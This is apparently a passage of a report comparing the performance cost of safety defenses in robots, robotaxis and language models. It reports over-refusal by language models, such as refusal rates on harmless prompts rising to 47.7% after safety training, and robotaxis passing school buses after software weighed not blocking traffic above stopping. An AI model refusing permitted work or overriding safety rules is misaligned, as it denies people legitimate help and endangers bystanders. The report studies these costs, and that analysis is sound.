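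A person's answer can also be wrong. According to Markey's office, federal investigators found that a Waymo passed a school bus that had its stop sign extended after a remote agent gave the car incorrect information. Fewer requests may therefore reduce protection in some situations but also give people fewer chances to mislead the car.

### What changed in 2026

Waymo's main remedy was to reduce the number of requests from its cars. One of its managers explained in ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026) that the company can now mark a region as having a blackout, so cars there no longer need to ask about dark signals. An internal alert also warns staff when such requests suddenly increase. The county transportation authority, SFCTA, adds that Waymo has introduced a triage system and more training for hotline staff, but that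 the company would not say when it would have more capacity to respond.

The state's rules deal more with getting cars out of the way. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced rules that require companies to answer first responders within 30 seconds. Emergency officials may declare an area off-limits, and companies must direct their cars to leave it within two minutes. Companies must also report data on immobilized vehicles and hard braking, which could eventually show how common both are.

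San Francisco had also asked the state to require emergency plans that grow with a company's fleet. The first rules the regulator proposed after the blackout, in CPUC's *Track 1A Decision* (2026), cover permits, exemptions, airports and specially built vehicles, but not emergency plans.

A state bill, SB 1246, addressed the queue more directly. According to CalMatters, it would require enough communications capacity for the maximum number of remote sessions at once. IBTimes UK's *California Robotaxi Law 2028* (2026) reports that the bill has become law, with stronger requirements for operator support from 2028 and penalties for blocking emergency responders for more than 30 minutes.

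The blackout fix covers only one of the problems that can affect many cars at once. Cars that know a traffic light has lost power still have to decide whether a flooded street is passable. In November 2026, Waymo paused service in San Francisco again after several cars got stuck on flooded streets during a storm and caused traffic jams (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*).

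Making cars less hesitant everywhere would be risky, because they sometimes fail to stop or turn away when they should. The same month, California banned Waymo from freeways after its cars repeatedly drove into active construction zones. In one incident, three of them entered a closed section of Highway 101 (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*).

### When pulling over was the wrong fallback

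Pulling over instead of stopping in the traffic lane can also be dangerous, as a crash involving Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, showed. On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which braked but also hit her and stopped. The car then tried to pull over with her underneath and dragged her about 20 feet (6 m).

Cruise commissioned an investigation by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which published its report in January 2024 with a technical analysis by the engineering firm Exponent. Exponent found that the car's software had misclassified the crash as a side impact. The car was designed to move out of traffic after a side impact instead of staying where it was, and it reached 7.7 mph during the maneuver. The woman's lower legs were visible to one of its cameras, but the software didn't recognize or track them as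 belonging to a person.

In its November 2023 notice to the federal safety regulator recalling 950 vehicles, Cruise described the fault as attempting to pull over when the car should have stayed where it was. California regulators had already withdrawn the company's permission to carry passengers without a driver, and Cruise eventually ceased operations, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*.

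The rule made sense for minor collisions, because a damaged car standing in traffic can cause another crash. But to choose correctly between staying and moving, the car must detect what has just happened, and a fallback often starts when its perception of its surroundings is already wrong. The Cruise car should have stayed where it was, but staying was the wrong choice for a Waymo in front of an ambulance. If a company's software penalizes every blocked lane, more of its cars may move when they shouldn't.

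### Robots that fall when the power goes off

Factory robots usually have brakes that hold the arm when the power goes off. A walking robot has to keep adjusting its legs to stay upright, so cutting power to its motors can make it fall on someone beside it. If a 35 kg humanoid falls and its center of mass drops 0.6 m, it releases about 206 J. The energy limit for contact with a person's chest on the motor production line was 1.6 J. Only part of the fall's energy would reach the person, but even 1% would exceed that limit.

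IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, distinguishes three kinds of stop. Category 0 cuts power at once, category 1 brings the machine to a controlled stop and then cuts power, and category 2 stops it but keeps the power on. An emergency stop must be category 0 or 1. For a legged robot, category 1 could mean sitting or kneeling before power is cut. The software for Boston Dynamics' four-legged robot Spot has one emergency-stop setting that cuts motor power immediately and another that lets the robot settle on the ground first.

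A controlled stop takes longer, and the robot may keep moving toward a person while it sits down. The stop also needs working motors, sensors and balance software. If one of these has failed, the robot may fall anyway.

In 2025, a working group of the International Organization for Standardization was drafting ISO 25785-1, a safety standard for industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay stable. A study group on humanoids at the engineering association IEEE recommended defining stability in measurable terms and standardizing how to test it. Without such tests, a manufacturer can't show how reliably its robot gets to the ground safely, or how much room people should leave around it.

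### Robots that freeze in crowds

A robot can also stop because its planner can't find any movement that it classifies as safe. Peter Trautman and Andreas Krause named this the "freezing robot" problem in *Unfreezing the Robot* (2010). Their robots had to cross crowds. A planner for this task normally predicts each person's path separately and then looks for a route that avoids them all.

Predictions become less certain the further ahead the planner looks. Suppose the standard deviation of a person's predicted sideways position grows by 0.3 m with each second of prediction. To be 95% sure of avoiding that person three seconds from now, the robot must stay out of a strip about 3.5 m wide. If the person is walking down the middle of a 3 m corridor, the strip covers its full width, and the planner stops the robot or sends it on a long detour, even though people routinely pass each other in such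 corridors.

Trautman and Krause argued that better prediction isn't enough to solve this problem. When the gaps between people in a dense crowd are narrower than the robot, even a perfect forecast of where people would walk if the robot weren't there contains no free path. People get through because others shift slightly to let them pass, and a planner that predicts each person separately doesn't account for this.

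They therefore had the robot predict everyone's movement together, including its own. In simplified form, the probability of a set of paths is

p(r, f₁, …, fₙ) ∝ ψ(r, f₁, …, fₙ) × p(r) × p(f₁) × … × p(fₙ)

Here r is the robot's path, and f₁ to fₙ are the paths of the n people. The separate terms describe where each person and the robot would probably go alone. The factor ψ is close to 1 when everyone keeps a reasonable distance and falls toward zero when any two paths come too close at the same moment. The robot finds the most probable combination of paths, in which it and the people each give way a little, and follows its own path.

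Trautman, Ma and colleagues later tested an extended version in a busy university cafeteria (*Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, 2013). Over 488 runs, it performed about as well as a person steering the robot by remote control, at densities near one person per square metre. A planner that ignored cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often. Modeling cooperation therefore improved both safety and progress, perhaps because a robot that hesitates or swerves is harder for people to walk around.

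The method depends on people giving way. Someone looking at a phone may not, so the robot still has to watch for anyone who doesn't move as predicted and be able to stop in time. That is easier for a slow robot in a cafeteria than for a car. But drivers at a crowded intersection where the traffic lights are out also rely on each other to give way, and a car that waits until it is sure nobody else will move may never find a gap.

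## Is the cost larger for physical systems than for text systems?

The table collects the main cases so far. "Success lost" is the drop in completed tasks in ordinary use, in percentage points.

| Defense | Setting | Success lost | Time added | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image cleaning (RECLAIM) | Simulated arm | 1 point in bare scenes, 8 to 9 with harmless patches in view | 284 ms per step on average, mostly in pauses of about 6 s | 80 to 240 attempts per condition |
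| Checking the image against the joint sensors | Simulated arm | None measurable | Not reported | Could miss losses of a few points on single suites |
| Randomized smoothing with a vote | Simulated warehouse robots | About 30 points | Not reported | 120 robots per test on a tiny grid |
| Action filter at the electrical switches | Humanoid steered by a person | Unknown | Under 6 ms per step, plus freezes of up to 61 s | 12 attempts, none without the filter |
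| Rollback monitor (SafeLoop) | Simulated arm | None measurable | Not reported | 384 attempts per method; prevented accidents may hide losses |
| Predictive monitor (WAtcher) | Simulated arm | None measurable | 32 ms per decision | At least 5,000 attempts per figure |
| Slowing and stopping for people (Neuromeka) | Motor production line | None traced to the monitor | About 8% per motor | One five-hour run, reported by the maker |
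| One-second wait before emergency braking (Uber) | Test cars | Not measured | One second, in emergencies only | One investigated crash |
| Asking a person at dark traffic lights (Waymo) | Robotaxis | Not measured | 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in 11 hours | Company filing; share of needless stops unknown |

The rows for simulated arms can be roughly compared because they all measure success as the share of attempts completed, but the policies had different success rates before the defenses were added. WAtcher's policy completed 91% of its tasks without the monitor, while the policies tested with RECLAIM and SafeLoop completed 69% and 59% without those defenses. The 30-point loss from smoothing isn't comparable, because on that small grid a robot that pauses can block the other three.

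The times can't be ranked because they mix computing time per step, production time per motor and minutes spent stopped in an intersection. Zhu and colleagues timed RECLAIM only with an adversarial patch in view, so its delay in an undisturbed scene may differ. Neuromeka's 8% includes some necessary stops, Waymo's stops happened during a blackout, and Uber's wait was itself a safeguard against false alarms.

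### What guarding a language model costs

Companies guard language models with classifiers, which read a conversation and block replies that look harmful. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the company's first version for Claude raised computing costs by 23.7% and refusals of harmless queries by 0.38 percentage points. The next version adds about 1% to computing costs, an estimate based on Claude Opus 4.0 traffic. In a month of use with Claude Sonnet 4.5, it refused 0.05% of harmless queries.

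Much of the saving came from checking in two stages. A probe, a very small classifier, screens every exchange using the activations that Claude already computes as it writes. It passes suspicious exchanges to a larger classifier. A false alarm by the probe therefore leads to a little extra computing instead of a refusal, so Anthropic can make the probe sensitive. SAFE, the failure detector for robots, also uses a policy's internal features and takes less than 1 ms.

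The percentages measure extra computing, so they don't show how much longer a user waits, if at all. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) estimated the first version's overhead from the number of tokens (pieces of words) that the classifiers would process in 1,000 sampled exchanges.

Averages over all traffic also hide large losses in particular kinds of work. Anthropic has a less capable model answer when its safeguards flag a query to Claude Fable 5. The company reports that this happens in fewer than 5% of sessions on average and that some of the flagged requests are harmless. But *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article on independent tests of Fable 5, gives a fallback rate of 100% on the ProgramBench benchmark. In a biosecurity screening test in *BioFirewall* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5 refused to assess 37.6% of harmless biological sequences, while Claude Opus 4.8 refused 6.6% and Claude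 Haiku 4.5 essentially none.

The closest text equivalent to a drop in clean success rate comes from Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of Claude with identical weights but different safeguards. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, the blogger paddo (2026) reports from Anthropic's own results that Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work. Safeguards against cyberattacks caused the loss, although the affected tasks had nothing to do with cybersecurity.

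### What safety training costs

A developer can also train a model to be safer. This needs no extra classifier, but it may make the model worse at other things. In *Safety Tax* (2025), Huang, Hu and colleagues studied reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and found that safety training made them reason less well.

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, tried to eliminate that loss. At each training step, their method computes one direction of change that would improve safety, g_s, and one that would improve reasoning, g_r. If the two directions don't conflict, training proceeds as usual. If they do, meaning that g_s · g_r is negative, the method replaces g_s with

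g_s − (g_s · g_r / ‖g_r‖²) g_r

This removes the part of the safety change that works against reasoning and keeps the rest. The guarantee is exact only for very small steps, so some loss can still build up over a long training run.

On a model with 7 billion parameters, one method lowered the average score on five tests of mathematics, coding and knowledge from 65.5 to 64.8. Five other methods lowered it by 2.0 to 5.6 points. With the first method, the score on one coding test, LiveCodeBench, fell by six points, but gains on other tests partly offset that drop in the average.

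Safety training had a much larger effect on refusals. Sun and colleagues tested the model on three sets of harmless prompts designed to catch excessive refusals, and the original model refused 4.7% of them. After safety training it refused 47.7%, or 22.3% if the training also included harmless examples. The published reasoning scores seem to belong to the version that refused 47.7%, since its safety scores match, so it isn't clear that the version that refused 22.3% also preserved its reasoning.

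These prompts are much harder to judge than ordinary traffic, so 22.3% and 0.05% measure different things. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how researchers evaluate language models, concludes that such losses depend on the training and test methods, and that nobody should assume they are unavoidable. There is also no proof that defenses must make robots perform worse, since Tai's bound is too loose to imply a trade-off.

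### Where a body adds to the cost

Li and colleagues argue that safety is a different problem for robots than for language models. Actions can be irreversible, a delay can make a correct decision useless, and errors compound over a long task. Robots also often work to tight tolerances and may have no harmless way to refuse. These differences can raise the safety tax, but they didn't always do so in the earlier cases.

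A chatbot's answer is the same if it arrives half a second later, but a delay of only 100 ms cut a robot arm's success at setting a bowl on a moving plate from 71.5% to 40.5%. In a still scene, delays made the task take longer but lowered success only a little. The effect also depends on the length of the delay. If a 1% overhead lengthened a 49 ms policy run in proportion, it would add 0.5 ms, and a target moving at 10 cm/s would travel 0.05 mm in that time. Even a 23.7% overhead would add only 12 ms, or 1.2 mm of travel. A defense with as little overhead as Anthropic's classifiers would rarely make a robot miss a deadline, whereas RECLAIM doubles the average step time.

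Text companies can also avoid delay by checking conversations afterwards. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026), Claude assesses each conversation right after it replies, so the user doesn't have to wait for the check. This catches 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flags, with a false-positive rate of 1%. OpenAI sometimes runs its safety reasoning model asynchronously to keep delays low, according to *Exstill* (2026), a paper about a processor for language models. After a late alarm, a company can still investigate the account or improve its filters. If a robot's alarm comes after a collision, it can only help prevent later ones.

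Some defenses, but not all of them, interfere more with a robot's work when tolerances are small. Neuromeka's robot kept threading cables through holes with 0.3 to 0.6 mm of clearance during a shift with repeated slowdowns, because slowing an arm doesn't change its path. But an arm keeping the 5 cm margin used at the electrical switches could never reach a button 4 cm from a hazard.

Errors carry over because a wrong movement changes what the robot sees next. After two seconds of misdirected movement, one policy could complete only 36% of LIBERO's Long tasks, even with the patch gone. Software agents have a similar problem because each command changes the files that later commands use. If an agent makes 100 model calls for one task, and a classifier independently refuses 0.05% of harmless calls, about 5% of tasks will contain at least one refusal. Much of this cost therefore comes from the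 length of the task, for both robots and software agents.

Many physical actions can be retried. WAtcher's arm spent about half a second per attempt backing up, and its success rate did not measurably drop. Backing up can't undo some actions, such as spilling a liquid, but software agents also take actions they can't always reverse, such as making payments. Irreversibility mainly makes a missed hazard more harmful, which affects the benefit of a defense rather than its tax. It adds to the tax indirectly if designers respond by making alarms more sensitive. At WAtcher's most sensitive setting, the arm spent about three times as long retreating as at its least sensitive.

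The clearest difference is that some physical systems have no harmless way to refuse. When a chatbot declines a question, usually nothing in the world changes, and Fable 5's fallback still provides an answer. A stopped robotaxi can block an ambulance, and a humanoid that loses power can fall on someone. But an arm bolted to a table is more like a chatbot in this respect, because it can usually stop safely. On Neuromeka's line, stops and slowdowns made the work take only about 8% longer.

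### Where a body reduces it

A robot has sensors that an attacker can't alter with a printed pattern. Average clean success was 79.9% with the defense that compares the camera image with the joint sensors, and 80.0% without it. A text classifier has no second sensor, so it has to classify a request mostly from the words themselves, which may be identical for a student and a criminal.

Physical hazards are also often easier to define. The distance from a gripper to an obstacle is a number, and VLSA's filter corrects a command in 0.36 ms once the obstacle's position is known. There is no comparable formula for whether a chemistry question is dangerous. Robots lose this advantage when the rule is written in words. The filter that accepts written rules took about 220 ms per step in its slower mode and cut the success rate for moving a block from 100% to 40%.

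Preventing collisions can help a robot finish its task. VLSA, for example, raised success from 57.8% to 67.5%. Those scenes all contained obstacles, so WAtcher's 50 ordinary tasks are better evidence of how much a defense lowers normal performance. WAtcher's monitor probably lowers success by no more than about one point, less than the 5.1 points that Fable 5.1 lost on Terminal-Bench. Neither result represents all robots or all language models, but together they show that physical systems don't always lose more performance than text systems.

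### Unsafe completions count as successes

Most robot benchmarks count a task as completed if the object ends up in the right place, however it got there. *SafeStage* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces 97 simulated tasks in which the direct way to the goal is unsafe. In one, the robot must move a coffee can onto a plate while a bottle rests on the can. If it moves the can first, the bottle falls, but most benchmarks would still record a success. Across four policies, the robot completed 33.7% of attempts but only 9.8% safely, so about 71% of the completions were unsafe.

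Luo and colleagues designed their tasks to provoke such failures. In *SafeVLA-Bench*, Fan, Xu and colleagues (2026) found them in ordinary benchmarks with no added hazards. They classed an attempt as unsafe if, for example, a contact force exceeded 200 N, a bystander object moved more than 5 mm, or the robot tilted a held object by more than 15° when the task didn't require it. Among 15 policies with over 90% success on LIBERO, between 18% and 28% of attempts were unsafe. On RoboCasa-365, a benchmark of kitchen tasks, between 38% and 56% of successful attempts were unsafe.

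These shares depend on where the limits are set, and nudging a bowl by 6 mm may do no harm. But the shares still undermine the usual measure of how much a defense reduces performance, because a defense that stops a robot from slamming a bottle into a shelf may turn a recorded success into a recorded failure.

Suppose a robot without a defense completes 90 of 100 attempts, 65 safely and 25 unsafely. An added defense intervenes in 20 of the unsafe attempts. The robot completes 8 of these safely by another route and fails the other 12. The defense also makes it fail 3 attempts that it would otherwise have completed safely.

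| Result of 100 attempts | No defense | With defense |
|---|---|---|
| Completed | 90 | 75 |
| Completed safely | 65 | 70 |
| Completed unsafely | 25 | 5 |

The defense lowers the usual success rate by 15 points, but raises it by 5 points if only safe completions count. The safety tax in the strict sense is about 5%, because the defense caused 3 of the 65 attempts that needed no intervention to fail. Researchers can't calculate this from either success rate, so they have to compare matching attempts with and without the defense.

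The reversal also happens in real data. On LIBERO's Object suite, Wilkinson and colleagues' whole-arm filter lowered success by about 10 points but raised collision-free success by about 17.

Tests of language models mostly avoid this problem by using separate sets of harmless and harmful prompts. In a robot test, a single attempt can combine a harmless task with an unsafe way of doing it. Published success rates may therefore overstate how much performance robots lose to safety defenses compared with language models.

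### Do text filters block safe robot commands?

Robots that take spoken or written commands can also use text defenses. In *RoboJailBench*, Yeke, Cai and colleagues (2026) tested whether such defenses make a robot's model refuse safe commands. They paired each of 590 images with a harmful and a safe command and had Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, a Google model for robots, answer "okay" or "deny". The two defenses were a safety prompt from Google and RoboGuard, which uses written rules and a description of the scene.

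The model accepted 93.7% of the safe commands without a defense, 98.0% with Google's prompt and 100% with RoboGuard. This apparent improvement may not be real, because the same undefended model accepted 97.6% in a separate test without attacks. But the results show no sign of widespread wrongful refusals. Acceptance fell in only one of 12 combinations of defense and image set, from 93.3% to 90.0%, or three commands out of 90.

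However, the safe commands were easy to recognize as safe, such as "Slow the robot arm near a human" and "Navigate around a fragile object". A household robot will more often get a command like "cut the bread", which mentions no precaution and involves a knife. The test is also too small to detect rare refusals. Even with no refusals in 590 commands, the true refusal rate could be as high as 0.5%, ten times the rate for Claude's classifiers.

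A robot policy can also accept a command and then fail to carry it out. Luo and colleagues tested policies with safety warnings added to the instructions. A general request to be safe barely changed the results. A specific warning, such as not to move the can until the bottle was safe, cut completed attempts from 33.7% to 22.0% and safe completions from 9.8% to 5.9%. Because safe completions also fell, the way unsafe ones are counted can't explain the loss. The policies may have performed worse because the longer instructions were unlike those in their training.

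### An experiment that could settle the question

A fair comparison would give the same model the same harmless tasks in two forms. In the text form, the model would rearrange objects by sending commands to a program that carries out each one exactly and waits for the next. In the physical form, it would use a robot arm. Both forms would have the same kind of monitor, set to the same rate of false alarms per decision. Researchers would then compare how much the monitor reduces safe completions and how much time it adds in each form.

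The physical world would have to keep moving while the defense computes, so a simulator that pauses wouldn't work. The researchers should also vary whether the objects move and whether the system can retry after an alarm. If the defense reduces performance more in physical systems than in text systems only when objects move, deadlines are the cause. If the difference appears only when an alarm ends the task, the cause is the fallback that follows the alarm.

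Such a test would need to be large. If about 90% of attempts succeed without the defense, detecting a two-percentage-point difference between the drop in success rate for text systems and the drop for physical systems takes roughly 7,000 attempts in each of four conditions: text and physical, with and without the defense. At one minute per attempt, the physical half would take one robot arm almost ten days of continuous operation, or ten arms about a day. Using identical starting scenes in every condition could reduce the number of attempts needed.

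## Who bears the cost, and what that does to deployment

A company decides how cautious its machines should be, but other people bear some of the consequences. A needless stop may delay strangers as well as customers, and an accident may injure someone who never dealt with the company. Who bears these consequences affects how readily the machines stop and where companies use them.

### A model of the operator's choice

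Suppose a robotaxi operator can choose how easily its cars stop. A more sensitive setting causes more false stops (F per million miles) and fewer accidents (A per million miles). Each false stop costs c, which includes delay, discomfort and the occasional injury, and each accident does harm worth h. If the operator pays a share p of the cost of false stops and a share q of the accident harm, it saves the most money by minimizing

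pcF + qhA

The best setting for everyone together minimizes cF + hA.

In this invented example, a false stop costs $100, an accident costs $40,000, and doubling the false stops halves the accidents. The last three columns are in thousands of dollars per million miles.

| False stops | Accidents | Total cost to everyone | Operator's cost if it pays for all stops and a quarter of the harm | Operator's cost if it pays for a quarter of the stops and all the harm |
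|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 | 170 | 50 | 162.5 |
| 200 | 2 | 100 | **40** | 85 |
| 400 | 1 | **80** | 50 | 50 |
| 800 | 0.5 | 100 | 85 | **40** |
| 1,600 | 0.25 | 170 | 162.5 | 50 |

The setting with the lowest total cost causes 400 false stops and one accident per million miles. An operator that pays for only a quarter of the harm from accidents chooses 200 false stops, which doubles the accidents. If it instead pays for only a quarter of the cost of stopping, it chooses 800, and other people put up with twice as many needless stops as at the lowest-cost setting. Either choice raises the total cost from $80,000 to $100,000.

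In this example F × A is always 400, so the operator's cheapest setting is

F = √(400qh / pc)

The operator's choice of setting depends only on the ratio q/p. An operator that pays a quarter of the cost of harm and a quarter of the cost of delay still chooses the best setting. If a court then made it pay for all the harm, while others still bore most of the delay, it would choose a setting with 800 false stops and the total cost would rise. Stricter liability for accidents therefore improves the outcome only if the operator had been too careless.

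Both kinds of imbalance occur in practice. Waymo bore few of the consequences when its stalled cars held up an ambulance during the San Francisco blackout. Rules for assigning blame can also shift the consequences of needless braking onto other drivers. In *Blame-Free Robotaxi Crashes Are Still Crashes*, Koopman imagines a robotaxi that brakes harder than people expect, so human drivers often hit it from behind. The company could say none of the crashes were its fault, even if its cars crashed twice as often as human drivers. The opposite imbalance occurs when a car passes too close to pedestrians, which saves its passengers time but puts most of the risk on the pedestrians.

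### Why prevented deaths are hard to count

An operator notices false stops long before it can measure a change in serious accidents. Suppose a fleet changes its alarm threshold and compares the accidents before and after. If accidents occur independently at a rate r per mile, the number in M miles varies by chance with a standard deviation of √(rM). To have an 80% chance of detecting a true drop of a fraction f, at the usual 5% significance level, the expected difference must be about 2.8 times its standard deviation. Each period must then cover about

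M = 7.84(2 − f) / (rf²)

The table applies this formula to three kinds of event. IIHS counted 64 police-reportable crashes in about 50 million driverless Waymo miles, which gives the rate in the second row. The death rate is an assumed round figure, and the rate of false stops comes from the invented example.

| Event | Rate per million miles | Miles needed to detect a 20% drop | Miles needed to detect a 50% drop |
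|---|---|---|---|
| False stop | 400 | 0.9 million | 0.12 million |
| Police-reportable crash | 1.28 | 276 million | 37 million |
| Death | 0.01 | 35 billion | 4.7 billion |

Waymo had driven 170.7 million miles without a human driver by the end of 2025. IIHS's figure covers 2021 to 2024, so about 120 million of those miles must date from 2025. At that pace, detecting a 20% change would take three days for false stops, more than two years for police-reportable crashes and almost three centuries for deaths. A larger fleet would need less time, but software changes every few months. If a release drives 20 million miles before it is replaced, that is too few to detect even a halving of police-reportable crashes.

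Smaller fleets have almost no useful crash statistics. Tesla's robotaxis in Austin had covered about 700,000 paid miles when Fortune (2026) reported on their crashes. At Waymo's rate, a fleet would have about one police-reportable crash in that distance, so a count of zero or two would be weak evidence of whether Tesla's fleet was safer or less safe than Waymo's. IIHS notes that companies must report crashes but not mileage. Only Waymo publishes its mileage, so nobody outside the other companies can calculate their crash rates.

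Operators can learn faster by counting dangerous events that don't end in a crash, such as driving past a stopped school bus. But they have to know which events to count, and they may miss an unfamiliar hazard.

### Cars that drive more assertively

Waymo has made its cars less deferential. Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management, told the Wall Street Journal that the company had been trying to make them "confidently assertive" and that this was necessary to expand in San Francisco (Bindley (2025), in *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies*). He said overly passive cars disrupt traffic.

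This change has two possible explanations under the model. Excessive caution drove away some Waymo customers, such as a San Francisco rider who avoided taking its cars downtown after one got stuck for several minutes behind a double-parked vehicle. It also delayed other drivers, so some of the added assertiveness may have corrected a setting that was too cautious for everyone. But the risks of assertiveness fall partly on people outside the car. A pedestrian told Bindley that a Waymo began accelerating as soon as he had cleared the front of it.

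Crash data can't yet show which effect is larger. Waymo reported that its cars had 91% fewer crashes involving serious injury or death than human drivers, but that figure combines miles from before and after the change. IIHS's data end in 2024, before most of the behavior Bindley describes.

A December 2025 recall shows how a measure against blocking traffic can weaken a safety rule. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo designed its cars to avoid blocking priority vehicles, including buses. In August 2025, a software release changed how the cars predict what other vehicles will do. Some cars then stopped for a school bus, calculated that they were blocking it or another priority vehicle, and drove on while the bus still had its lights flashing or its stop arm out.

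The fault affected 3,067 cars and led to 12 citations but no collisions. Waymo updated the software to prioritize staying stopped for a school bus over clearing the way. But The Verge's *Why Waymo is having a hard time stopping for school buses* (2026) reports at least four more violations in Austin after the update, out of at least 24 since the school year began.

The Verge links these failures to the more assertive driving style. Missy Cummings, a robotics professor at George Mason University, instead suspects a shift toward a single neural network that learns from human driving. The recall report attributes them to a change in prediction and doesn't mention assertiveness. In at least one later violation, the car first stopped cautiously to check with a remote agent whether the bus had active signals, and the agent misinformed it, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle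 Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

### When Waymo restricted its own service

Austin's school district asked Waymo to stop driving during the busiest school bus hours. Waymo declined and disputed the district's assessment of the risk (FOX 7 Austin, *Waymo to file voluntary software recall*), saying its software fixes were sufficient (Axios, *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, 2025). A pause would have cost Waymo fares, while most of the risk from continuing fell on children outside its cars. The Verge quotes a newsletter in which Koopman called the decision a gamble with children's lives.

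Waymo did restrict its service after two other problems. On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo detected deep water on a road with a 40 mph limit and slowed down, but still drove into it. The same day, Waymo stopped its cars from driving at times and in places where faster roads had a high risk of flooding (NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026)).

In May, seven Waymos in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes under construction. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) says the software failed to recognize the construction zones or gave too much weight to avoiding other freeway hazards. Waymo restricted freeway driving for about five weeks while it fixed the software. California imposed a freeway ban in November, so the fix evidently wasn't enough.

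This pattern fits the model, since floods and freeway crashes threaten Waymo's own passengers and cars, while the school-bus problem mainly threatens other people. But three cases are too few to establish the explanation. Freeway construction zones also put road workers at risk, and Waymo may have judged the danger near school buses to be smaller. The cases do show that a company can respond to an unsolved hazard by avoiding the conditions in which it occurs. Passengers then lose service at certain times and places, and the success rate of completed trips doesn't include that loss.

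### Selling speed

In October 2025, Tesla added a mode called "Mad Max" to Full Self-Driving (Supervised), its driver-assistance system. Tesla's release note described "higher speeds and more frequent lane changes than HURRY", the next fastest mode, as quoted in SlashGear's *Tesla's 'Mad Max Mode' Has The Government's Attention*. Tesla recommended Mad Max to people who were running late, according to *Feds probe Tesla about its “Mad Max” mode*.

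Tesla's FSD used to let drivers set a maximum speed. Tesla replaced that control with five modes that determine both speed and driving style, and in August 2026 its head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, indicated that the control would not return. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports that some owners find the standard mode too fast and often take over because the speed is wrong (*特斯拉确认不会恢复FSD用户自定义最高速度功能，引发车主不满*, 2026). Owners also pay any speeding fines.

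Tesla gains from selling a faster drive, while the driver is responsible for breaking the law. NHTSA stated that the person behind the wheel is fully responsible for driving the vehicle. But Tesla bears some of the cost too, since it recently lost a wrongful-death lawsuit and will have to pay hundreds of millions of dollars.

A Belgian road-safety group found that the system exceeded the speed limit in most of the 30 km/h zones tested around Brussels (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Tesla Full Self-Driving repeatedly exceeded speed limits, attempted prohibited cyclist passes*). The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a campaign group, has asked regulators to reject two of the system's speed functions (ETSC, 2026, *Tesla FSD speed offset function breaches UN and EU rules*). Neither source shows how many crashes the speeding causes.

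### Factories and insurers

A factory owner bears more of the cost of both stops and injuries than a robotaxi operator does. The owner loses output when a robot stops and, in the United States, usually has to provide workers' compensation after an injury, whoever was at fault. Compensation doesn't cover all of a worker's losses, so the model still predicts somewhat too little caution, but the shortfall is smaller than when the injured person is a stranger.

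The production lost to stopping also affects whether the owner puts up a fence. With the learned monitor, Neuromeka's motor line lost about a minute of output per loading visit. If a visit took two minutes, the line would lose one minute more with a fence whose gate stopped the robot. That extra minute is 7% to 8% of production with a visit every 12 to 15 minutes, but 0.2% with one visit per eight-hour shift. In the second case, a fence may be the better choice because it is simpler to certify. A collaborative robot, designed to work without a fence, could therefore end up behind one even if its monitor worked well.

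There is little evidence on how many buyers fence their collaborative robots, run them slowly or keep them on easy tasks, and sales figures don't include this information. The gap between 9% and 23% in Neuromeka's replay is a reason for a factory to avoid the strictest rule, but it comes from one station and isn't evidence of what other buyers choose.

Insurance could make an operator pay regularly for a rare harm, because premiums are due whether or not an accident happens. But an insurer has as little data as the operator. It can price known hazards, such as high speed, but would need years of claims to learn whether a new alarm threshold had made a fleet safer. Insurers publish little about their terms for such machines, so it isn't clear whether they reward cautious settings.

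### How rules change the balance

A mandatory standard can limit the operator's choice directly, for example by requiring cars to brake for pedestrians. Liability makes the operator pay for more of the harm. Fines can do the same, but when police in San Bruno, California, stopped a Waymo for an illegal U-turn in September 2025, state law didn't let them ticket a car without a driver. Bindley reported that the law was about to change.

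A software recall costs a robotaxi company much less than a conventional recall costs a carmaker. Waymo owns its cars and can update them remotely. It had finished updating them for the school-bus fault two weeks before it decided on a recall. The recall mainly made the fault public, with dates and numbers the company might not otherwise have published.

Reporting rules also make rare harms more visible, but voluntary reporting is unattractive to companies because they do the work while everyone benefits from the information. NHTSA had proposed a voluntary program called AV STEP, in which companies would report and disclose more about their automated vehicles in exchange for possible exemptions from safety standards. It withdrew the proposal in June 2026 because it expected few companies to join (Crowell, *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026).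 The Alliance for Automotive Innovation had warned that the reporting burden would probably outweigh the benefits for most applicants. The National Safety Council, a nonprofit, wanted the program to be mandatory.

### Brakes without a pedal

On the day it withdrew AV STEP, NHTSA proposed changing FMVSS 135, the federal standard for car brakes, which currently requires a foot control. The proposal would remove this requirement for vehicles that only software can drive but keep the existing limits on stopping distance (NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Launches Commonsense Updates to Brake Pedal Requirements for AVs*).

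A pedal in a car with no driver isn't clearly a safety defense. The law firm Crowell points out that a passenger could press it by accident and interfere with the automated system. Removing it may therefore save money without making anyone less safe.

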